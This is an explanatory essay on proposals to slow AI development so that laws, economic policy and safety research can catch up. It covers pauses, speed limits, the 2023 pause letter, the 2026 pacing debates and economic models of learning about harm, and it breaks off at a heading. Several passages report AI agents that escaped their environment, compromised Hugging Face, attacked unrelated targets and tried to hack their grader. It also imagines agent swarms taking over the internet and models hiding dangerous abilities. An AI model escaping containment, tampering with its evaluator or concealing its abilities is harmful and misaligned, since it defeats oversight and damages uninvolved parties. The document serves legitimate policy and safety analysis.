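# Slowing AI to buy time for laws, economic policy and safety research

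## What slowing AI to buy time means

Slowing AI to buy time is a proposal for companies or governments to hold back the development of artificial intelligence so that protections are ready before its most dangerous forms are. Supporters argue that powerful AI may cause serious harm through misuse, accidents or sudden job losses. The measures that would reduce this harm take time, because legislatures have to pass laws, agencies have to hire staff and researchers have to run experiments one after another. They conclude that if AI develops more slowly, more of these measures will be in place by the time it could cause that harm.

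A slowdown is meant to get safeguards ready before the AI they are supposed to handle arrives. If it held back safety research as much as AI capability, it would not help that research catch up, though it might still give a parliament time to pass laws. The argument also depends on irreversibility, meaning that nobody can fully withdraw a technology after scaling it up. If companies could always withdraw a harmful system, society could build first and retreat at the first sign of trouble. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, models irreversibility as a rule that the level of technology can stay the same or rise but never fall. Real AI is partly reversible. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose files are already public.

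Scaling AI can mean development, in which companies train more capable systems, or deployment, in which people use those systems more widely. Slowing one need not slow the other, and which one to slow depends on the harm to be prevented. Mass unemployment requires deployment, but a laboratory accident can happen during development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents at the developer OpenAI escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its development work.

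### Ways to slow down

A pause is a temporary stop to training, testing or release. It can end on a set date or when a condition is met. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a conditional pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would stop certain research, and other developers would stop related work once notified. They would then analyse the capability, put precautions in place and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The length of the pause would depend on how long the precautions take, which suits the goal of buying time.

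Pacing means continuing at a slower rate. Its sharpest form is a speed limit, which caps how much anyone may scale up the technology in a given period. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's version, a regulator sets a maximum level for each date. Firms pay nothing if they stay below it, and they cannot pay to exceed it. The speed limit is adaptive if the regulator resets it as new information arrives.

An example with invented numbers shows how a speed limit differs from a pause and from a fixed ceiling. Suppose the largest training run (the long computation that produces a model) uses 100 units of computing power today, and this figure doubles every year. Suppose also that a harm becomes possible at 1,000 units, and that the safeguard against it takes six years to build.

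| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| One-year pause | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Speed limit of 50% a year | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 | 759 | 1,139 |
| Fixed ceiling of 400 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

With no limit, training runs pass 1,000 units in year 4, two years before the safeguard exists. The one-year pause delays this to year 5, which is still too early. The speed limit delays it to year 6, just in time, as would a two-year pause. The fixed ceiling prevents the harm altogether, but from year 6 onward it also blocks systems that the safeguard has made tolerable, so anyone who only wanted to buy time would lift it then. The figures for the pause are also somewhat optimistic, because they assume that growth resumes at the old rate. Chips and algorithms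 that accumulate during the pause (an overhang) could let developers catch up fast.

The example counts computing power because it is hard to write a rule about capability when nobody knows exactly what a system can do before training it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, argued in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) that limiting computing power is practical. Governments can measure it more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and few firms supply the specialised chips. The Institute recommended requiring a completed risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of computing power. A cap would go further than this condition but would need the same enforcement measures, including monitoring data centres and checking the identity of cloud providers' customers.

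Other measures slow deployment. In a staged release, a developer opens a system to a few users first and widens access later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had to release its model GPT-5.6 this way in 2026, delaying the full rollout and splitting it into restricted tiers, after officials judged the model's capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on its rival Anthropic. A tax on adoption is gentler because firms still decide how much to use the technology, but pay a charge that rises with their use. The regulator knows the size of the charge but not how quickly adoption will grow under it, which is a problem if the aim is to keep adoption below a dangerous level until a certain date.

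### What the time is for

Mitigation means anything that makes the harm itself less likely or smaller. The measures people hope to finish during a slowdown are laws, economic policies and technical safety work.

One legal example is the Future of Life Institute's proposal to make developers of general-purpose AI strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm their systems cause even if they had not been careless. A legislature has to pass such a rule, and courts then have to work out, case by case, when a system rather than its user caused the damage. In economic policy, one option is wage insurance, in which the state pays part of the difference when a worker displaced by automation takes a lower-paid job. It needs a budget, an office to run it and reliable records of earnings. Safety researchers want a test that reveals whether a model is concealing a dangerous ability. They have to invent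 the test, then try it on models deliberately trained to hide things.

Koh and Sanguanmoo list AI safety research and vaccines as technical remedies, and say that the wish to buy time for such measures is widespread among the leading AI companies. This reason for slowing down is mitigation, meaning that harms can shrink during the delay.

The rival reason for slowing AI is to learn whether and how advanced AI is harmful. Nobody knows this yet, but it may become clear as time passes. Until then, slowing down keeps open the choice to stop.

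### From Butler to the pause letter

Worry about the speed of machines is older than computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains a chapter called *The Book of the Machines*, in which the narrator translates a treatise by a writer from an imaginary country. This writer is not afraid of any existing machine. He fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", and he asks whether people should not check the movement while they still can. (Koh and Sanguanmoo quote the lines as Butler's own opinion, but in the novel they belong to the invented author.)

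He wants to go much further than a slowdown and destroy the more advanced machines already in use, though he grants that they are harmless in themselves. His reason, given a little later, is that he doubts it will ever be safe to trust a machine's moral sense. If no safeguard will work, delay only postpones the harm, so buying time makes sense for people who are worried about the technology but fairly hopeful about the remedies.

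The modern discussion owes a good deal to Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down without thinking the idea through. She argued that they worked extremely hard on technical alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its designers intend) despite its enormous difficulty, yet treated the difficulty of coordinating many people as a reason to give up. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try any particular measure, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the subject deserved work.

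Grace's definition of slowing down includes a general loss of speed (for instance, because funding falls), a shift of effort from riskier research to other work, and a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. Most of the methods she listed are ordinary, such as laboratories agreeing in advance on when to pause, governments restricting the supply of computing power through trade rules, and funders moving their money.

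She also argued that restraint is common in the history of technology. Biologists organised a moratorium on early experiments with recombinant DNA. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while, by Grace's figure, 500,000 people died every year. The vaccine case supports her claim that societies can hold back even a very valuable technology, but it is a weak argument for doing so, and she herself wrote of "probably-excessive caution". She also remarked that people tend to treat a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. The case for buying time needs only a temporary delay, provided something useful is finished during it.

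Three months later the idea reached the general public. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should otherwise impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed. The proposal applied to development, not deployment. The Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that systems already on the market could stay there and that a threshold of computing power could determine which systems the pause covered.

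The letter is fairly specific about the use of the six months. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Developers would also help policymakers to speed up a long list of other measures:

- new regulatory authorities for AI, and the tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
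- watermarking, so that people can tell synthetic material from real
- auditing and certification, and liability for harm
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause

Nearly all of this is mitigation, as is the letter's closing wish to "give society a chance to adapt". The appeal to learning is in an earlier passage, according to which developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite this passage as evidence that learning was a key rationale of the letter. Their reading of the passage is fair, but it overstates the role of learning in the letter as a whole. Developers could become confident by finding out that a system was harmless all along or by making it safe, and the letter's programme is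 mostly about making systems safe. In *Policymaking in the Pause*, published three weeks later, the Institute argued that a pause would both give people time to understand the systems better and let slow government processes catch up.

Six months was too short for the second purpose, mitigation, taken alone. The Institute conceded in its answers to critics that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that the pause would at least channel the political will for them. The letter also quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast their computing power grows, which amounts to a speed limit. The signatories wrote that this point had come, but they requested a pause instead.

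No general pause followed. Anthony Aguirre (2024) wrote for the Institute a year later, in *The Pause Letter*, that the companies had, if anything, sped up. But governments had acted in the meantime. President Biden signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley in Britain, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act.

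Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, three years after the letter, call it premature. They argue that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal, but they wrote before the break-in at Hugging Face. By mid-2026, some people inside AI companies also wanted a slower pace. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition that summer for an international framework able to slow AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

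## The case for slowing: safeguards take longer to build than AI systems

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a longer argument in the same month as Pachocki's post. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (the frontier means the most capable systems of the day), Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his own father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. He therefore sees a real downside to delay, but he thinks it is worth it so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

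He did not think so in 2023, when a pause made little sense to him because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. In his view, the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so working on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. This is a good reason to think that alignment researchers would have wasted much of a pause in 2023, but a weaker reason to think that lawmakers would have. The pause letter also called for regulators, auditing and liability rules, and a parliament could have started on those without a more capable model to study.

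### Why Amodei changed his mind

One of the two developments that persuaded Amodei is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build the next generation of AI systems. He thinks this has made AI advance far faster since about the summer of 2026, and that progress could become too fast for people to understand and control the results. Political institutions have not sped up to match. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

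The other development was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them. They did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks it would be a mistake to blame OpenAI alone, because similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

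He therefore believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers spent the time on alignment. He does not say how much slower development would have to be, but his forecast allows a rough calculation. Suppose the critical level is the one at which a swarm could take over the internet, which he puts 6 to 12 months away. Gaining a year would stretch 6 months to 18, or 12 months to 24, so companies would have to advance at between a third and a half of their expected pace. Gaining two years would require between a fifth and a third of that pace. The delay Anthropic announced in November is small by comparison. It put off pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks.

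The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports four ways Amodei would use the extra time. Companies would improve their "operational excellence", which roughly means making fewer avoidable mistakes in training and testing. They would also work on alignment, interpretability (the science of finding out what happens inside a model) and more thorough testing. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a newsletter article by thezvi, quotes a more specific list from Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic. Thomas wants independent auditors with plenty of practice at overseeing AI companies, detailed investigations of individual incidents, stronger ways of controlling models, a large effort to automate alignment research, and better preparation against biological attack.

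### Slower, but not stopped

Amodei wants companies to pace development by taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. The first reason counts against a pause by the United States alone, but it has much less force against a pause that China also joined. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei does not say whether he would want a joint pause.

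The September essay has a three-step plan, though the steps need not come in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of its employees. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how well it aligns its models, including during training. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
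2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to make such agreements, so this step needs help from governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

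Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. But according to thezvi, the evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to keep their intellectual property secret.

Much of this plan is voluntary because laws take a long time to pass. Amodei argues that companies should set standards together while legislatures are still working. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), even the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the companies to slow down together, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

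By November, Amodei was proposing a specific limit on the speed of AI development. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a developer that finishes a model much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. During the wait, it still uses the new model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe, so this research can continue while capability development is delayed.

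The waiting period is looser than Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit because it does not limit the size of each improvement. If each model helps build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six rounds of self-improvement a year, and training time would reduce that number further. Anthropic's 14 days would allow up to 26.

### What restraint is good for

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself on this subject, makes a more general version of the argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He divides the task of developing AI safely into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer AI development and hold it back when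 safety requires it.

"Safety progress takes time," he writes, and every stage of development needs enough of that progress to make the next stage safe. Suppose a company could build its next generation of models in 6 months, but needs 9 months to learn how to make that generation safe. It can close the gap by speeding up the safety work or by waiting 3 months. It needs risk evaluation to know that the gap exists. If nobody does the safety work during the 3-month wait, the company faces the same danger at the end.

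A temporary restraint is therefore useful only if it improves the other two factors, but a permanent halt could prevent the disaster even if nobody ever learned to build safe systems. Carlsmith calls halting further progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". An international agreement that only halts progress is easier to design than one that also allows alignment research to continue and later approves new systems. The second kind needs people who can judge when a system is safe, and the countries involved might have to share their algorithms with those people.

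Carlsmith thinks having AI systems do alignment research would help a great deal, because human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow. But how much time the AI systems had would still matter, and companies can use the same systems to speed up work on capabilities.

Carlsmith says that some people accept that AI might kill or disempower humanity and still oppose restraint. In any scenario where survival requires a significant slowdown, he argues, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a strong reply to someone who rejects restraint in principle, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the attempt would fail or make matters worse. Carlsmith agrees that the hard questions are about whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice. He finds the case especially strong for "building the brakes", which means gaining the option to slow down if stronger evidence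 of danger appears.

### The letter of July 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", a signed statement dated 28 July 2026, also asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks", improve security and strengthen oversight. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools for slowing down together.

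The signatories included Amodei and Pachocki, several of Anthropic's other founders, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. A few days after publication, 1,324 employees had signed (Willison, 2026). On the first evening, the list had 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its laboratory DeepMind (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, this was 9.8% of Anthropic, 3.3% of OpenAI and 1.9% of Google DeepMind. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so these small shares do not show that the other employees disagreed.

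Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic wrote that the world needs tools for pacing AI so that society can prepare. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

People signed for quite different reasons. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, though he calls the number very approximate. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, expects things to go extraordinarily well with "even moderate prudence". Ball says he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI advancing much faster than it does today. This is compatible with the fractions above, because if automated research made progress ten times as fast as now, a third of that pace would still be more than three times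 today's.

### Time for society to adapt

Slowing AI would buy time for more than alignment. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that companies might have to slow down so that society has time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported. Even a perfectly obedient model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital would need time to repair them.

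Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that until recently, human delays created automatic buffers between one model and the next. Researchers used this time to explore what a model could do and design better tests, while everyone else adapted and strengthened their infrastructure. He thinks the buffers are already becoming too short. One of his examples is Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Defenders have little time to repair their systems before anyone can download models of similar ability.

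Hammond expects the problem to get far worse once companies fully automate AI research, with improvements that recently took three to six months arriving at least every 24 hours. He also reports that a straight line through past release dates predicts a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. That extrapolation is weak evidence, since release dates are a poor measure of how much better each model is, and Hammond himself doubts that daily releases would make sense. But his argument depends only on new capabilities arriving faster than people can respond to them, not on the exact rate.

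He proposes artificial buffers between major advances. The companies would form a consortium with narrow exemptions from competition law. It would share safety practices, pay for independent testing, collect incident reports and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays.

Whether a slowdown gives defenders more time depends on who slows down. In the Mythos example, defenders have from when the leading company gives them access until others release an equivalent model. If only the leader slows down, defenders have less time before imitators match its next model. They have more time if the imitators also slow down, or if the leader gives them the new model well before everyone else. Adaptation can therefore require giving some people a model early while delaying its wider release, whereas alignment researchers mainly want slower development.

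### What the companies have promised

Koh and Sanguanmoo claim that leading AI companies widely wish to buy time. They cite the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which set out how each company will handle dangerous capabilities.

Some companies have made promises of this kind. thezvi reprints a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders collected several and asked the companies to keep them. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing scaling or delaying deployment whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with its safety procedures. In 2025 OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model that reached a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. Both are promises to wait for safeguards. Meta promised in 2025 to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that "cannot be mitigated", which is closer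 to abandoning a dangerous system than to delaying it until safeguards are ready.

But Anthropic's 2026 framework, the version Koh and Sanguanmoo cite, is a poor example. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge in this version and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's promise also turned out to be narrower than it sounds. When OpenAI invoked the critical level for its model Astra in August 2026, it locked the model down and took extra precautions, but it did not want an extended pause and still planned to release Astra soon.

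Better evidence that leaders of AI companies widely say they want to buy time appeared after Koh and Sanguanmoo published their paper in June 2026. Two of the companies endorsed the July letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. Most of these leaders want to buy time together. This also explains how Anthropic could abandon a promise to pause alone in February and support coordinated pacing in July, because a company that expects its rivals to overtake it may see little safety in waiting by itself. However, public endorsements are easy to make, and they are weaker evidence of what a company will do than a binding rule.

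### What has to be true

The case for buying time assumes, among other things, that harm rises with scale. Amodei relies on this assumption when he imagines a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that harms are harder to mitigate when a technology is used at larger scale. Amodei's comparison with bacteria partly conflicts with their assumption, because it implies that more capable models are more useful for safety research. If the models of 2028 are more useful still, a year of delay might be worth more then than now.

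The case for slowing also depends on safeguards needing calendar time, not only money or staff. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others. If adding staff were enough, there would be no need to slow down. But extra staff help less with work that has to happen in sequence, such as successive experiments or the passage of a bill, and auditors become good at their job by doing it repeatedly.

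Someone also has to use the extra time to build safeguards. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a harmful technology becomes safe at a rate that depends only on its scale and the date, not on anyone's effort. In practice, a company could use a delay to prepare its next product, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators on the premises. Legislators can waste the time too. Stanton (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled.

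This case for slowing also depends on whether the work on safeguards can succeed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism of the July letter appears in thezvi's article on it, thinks human security measures are futile once recursive self-improvement begins in earnest. He thinks the right way to address superintelligent AI is not to build it. Someone who shares this view could still support a slowdown, but only as a step towards a halt.

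Finally, the slowdown has to last as long as the work takes. Carlsmith expects it to become harder to maintain, because governments can restrict access to computing power more easily than research on algorithms. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside the restrictions will produce increasingly capable systems.

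## Slowing down in order to learn

People who want to buy time for safeguards usually already believe that advanced AI is dangerous, but someone who is unsure can also favour a slowdown to find out whether it is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a technology brings society 10 units of benefit a year if it is harmless and does 30 units of damage a year if it is harmful. The probability that it is harmful, p, is 0.2. On average it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, so adoption looks sensible. Suppose also that only the next two years matter, and that nobody can withdraw the technology once society adopts it. Adopting now is then worth 4. If society instead waits a year and learns in that time whether the technology is harmful, it will adopt it only if it is harmless. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice as much as adopting now.

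If society waited a year and got no news, it would be left with only 2. The option value of waiting, which is the value of being able to choose after the news, is therefore 6. That is more than the 2 that society expects to lose by giving up the first year. But if society could withdraw the technology later, and the news would come even without waiting, it would do better to adopt at once and get 2 + 8 = 10. If harm came to light only through use, waiting would bring no news and would waste a year.

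Economists who model AI regulation broadly accept this logic, but they disagree about whether the information comes with time (learning by waiting) or only from scaling up and using the technology (learning by doing).

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the case in which the passage of time alone reveals whether a new technology is harmful. Each sector of their economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability p, the new technology is harmful, which means that a disaster will occur at some point, when it turns out to have many damaging uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. From then on, every sector still using it suffers damage each year. Some sectors can go back to the old technology, but others cannot. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, since a system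 that writes better text also writes better disinformation.

Scaling here means deployment. The new technology improves at the same rate no matter how many sectors use it, so adopting it slowly does not slow its development.

If the technology is harmful, the disaster arrives at random at a rate of h a year, so the average wait is 1/h years. As long as nothing happens, p falls according to Bayes' rule:

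dp/dt = −h p (1 − p)

A year without a disaster is evidence that a technology is safe, because a harmful one might have caused a disaster by then. Let p be the probability that the technology is harmful, and h the yearly rate at which a harmful technology causes disaster. Then t years without a disaster multiply the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), by e^(−ht). If p = 0.20 and h = 0.1, the odds start at 0.25. Ten years without a disaster multiply them by about 0.37, which lowers the odds to 0.092 and p to about 0.084. There is also a chance of about 13% that the disaster happens within the ten years, which would show that the technology is harmful.

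This kind of learning is slow. In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set h at 0.05, so six months without visible harm lower p only from 0.200 to 0.196. Society would learn almost nothing from a six-month pause, like the one the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, if people merely waited for harm to appear. For p to fall to 0.084 in six months, h would have to be 2, which means that the harm from a harmful technology would take half a year on average to appear. People can learn much from a short pause only if harms appear quickly or researchers actively look for them.

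### When a sector should switch

Suppose a planner wants the best outcome for society as a whole. Before any disaster, she should use the new technology in a sector if

N − O > p h η [ O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − N)/(ρ − g_N) ]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The discount rate ρ measures how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. The growth rates of the two technologies are g_N and g_O.

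The left side is what the sector gains by using the new technology now. The right side is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, multiplied by the resulting loss. That loss is all the future output of the old technology, plus the amount by which future damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g converts a yearly amount that grows at rate g into a present value. The condition includes no other future effects because sectors can switch back freely until the disaster, so the planner only has to weigh the gain from using the technology for the next moment against the risk of doing so.

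Over time, p falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so more sectors meet the condition, starting with those where potential damage is low. Adoption is therefore gradual and usually speeds up. Expected damage is proportional to p, so a fall in p from 0.04 to 0.02 roughly doubles the potential damage society can tolerate, and a fall from 0.04 to 0.01 roughly quadruples it.

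In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies start out equally good, that the old one grows by 2% a year, and that the discount rate is 4%. They start p at 0.20, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser harms. If the new technology is harmful, this takes 20 years on average to become clear (h = 0.05), half of the sectors using it cannot switch back (η = 0.5), and damages range from one to five times a sector's gross output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

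Putting these parameters into the condition gives the share of sectors that should be using the new technology in each year, provided no disaster has happened:

| Year | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology grows 2.6% a year | 0% | 3% | 29% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| New technology grows 3.8% a year | under 1% | 5% | 14% | 30% | 58% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology is slightly ahead at first because it offers a bigger advantage, but it then falls well behind for two reasons. First, its damages grow as fast as its benefits, and a trapped sector bears them forever. At 2.6% growth, each unit of yearly damage beyond what the technology produces has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. At 3.8%, the present value is 500. Second, when future output grows almost as fast as people discount it, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a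 delay of a few years loses little of their value.

This result is less solid than the case for gradual adoption because it depends on a growth rate very close to the discount rate. If the discount rate is 5% instead of 4%, with everything else unchanged, full adoption takes about 36 years at the slower growth rate and about 32 at the faster one, so the order reverses. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that where damages are smaller than the technology's output, optimal adoption is higher when growth is faster, though still gradual.

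Private firms would switch sooner than the planner, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this if the government sets each sector's rate to equal the expected damage that firms leave to others. A single rate for all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. That is a problem if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as they might be for a social media platform that benefits from disinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors adopt freely and the others have to wait until a set date.

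### Learning by doing

In this model, a year without signs of harm is equally reassuring whether nobody uses the technology or everybody does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that learning depends on adoption, and reaches quite different advice.

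His model has two periods. In the first, society adopts AI to some extent x, between 0 (not at all) and 1 (fully). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The chance that a harmful technology reveals itself in the first period is exactly x. If nothing goes wrong, the probability of harm becomes

p(1 − x) / [p(1 − x) + 1 − p]

Suppose p starts at 0.2. Society learns nothing from a quiet period if it adopted no AI, so p stays the same. A quiet period lowers p to 0.11 if society adopted AI halfway, and to zero if it adopted AI fully. Society then chooses how much AI to use in the second period.

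Suppose that b is 1, d is 4 and benefits in the second period count 90% as much as benefits in the first. AI is then worth adopting on average if p is below 0.25. The table shows how much AI society should adopt in the first period if the planner is optimistic (p = 0.20) or mildly pessimistic (p = 0.26). The laboratory in the last two rows has a 50% chance of detecting harm, however much AI society uses.

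| How people learn about harm | Can society withdraw AI? | p = 0.20 | p = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not learn | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 69% | 47% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

(The January 2024 draft has algebra slips in two of its formulas, so these figures come directly from its expressions for expected value.)

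The pessimist reverses her decision and adopts fully when harm shows only in use and society can withdraw AI. Her expected payoff in the first period is 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04, but she learns whether AI is harmful. With probability 0.74 it is harmless, and she gains another 1 in the second period. After discounting, the plan is worth about 0.63, while not adopting is worth nothing. With these numbers, she should adopt fully as long as p, the probability that AI is harmful, is below about 0.39. A pause would be the wrong precaution because it would teach her nothing about whether AI is harmful.

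If society cannot withdraw AI, using more of it makes both planners more likely to discover the harm but leaves them with more harmful AI if they do. The optimist therefore adopts less than she would if she could learn nothing, and the pessimist adopts more. The optimist waits entirely only when a laboratory can find the harm and society cannot withdraw AI. Waiting in that case is close to the advice of Acemoglu and Lensman.

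So it matters a lot which harms people can discover without widespread use. Gans thinks tests before release work well when a product behaves in use much as it did in the test, which is why regulators rely on them for drugs and building materials. They work less well when harm depends on how people respond to the product. A short classroom study might show that generative AI makes students' work harder to assess and weakens their motivation, yet miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A new social media algorithm can seem harmless at first and change behaviour only after millions of people have used it.

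Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which he regards as similar to those of earlier information technologies. His argument does not apply to a catastrophe that kills everyone, because everyone in his model reaches a second period and can use what they learned in the first.

A small trial may avoid some of this problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, compares deploying it now, waiting and running a pilot. A business that waits keeps its choice open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. Running a pilot costs something, but the business gains this knowledge and can still refuse to go further. A regulator could use staged releases in the same way, if the harm in question shows up on a small scale and the trial itself is not dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face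 is an awkward example, because people learned a lot from running AI agents long before the agents were in general use, but the trial also harmed a company that had nothing to do with it.

### When the firm knows more than the regulator

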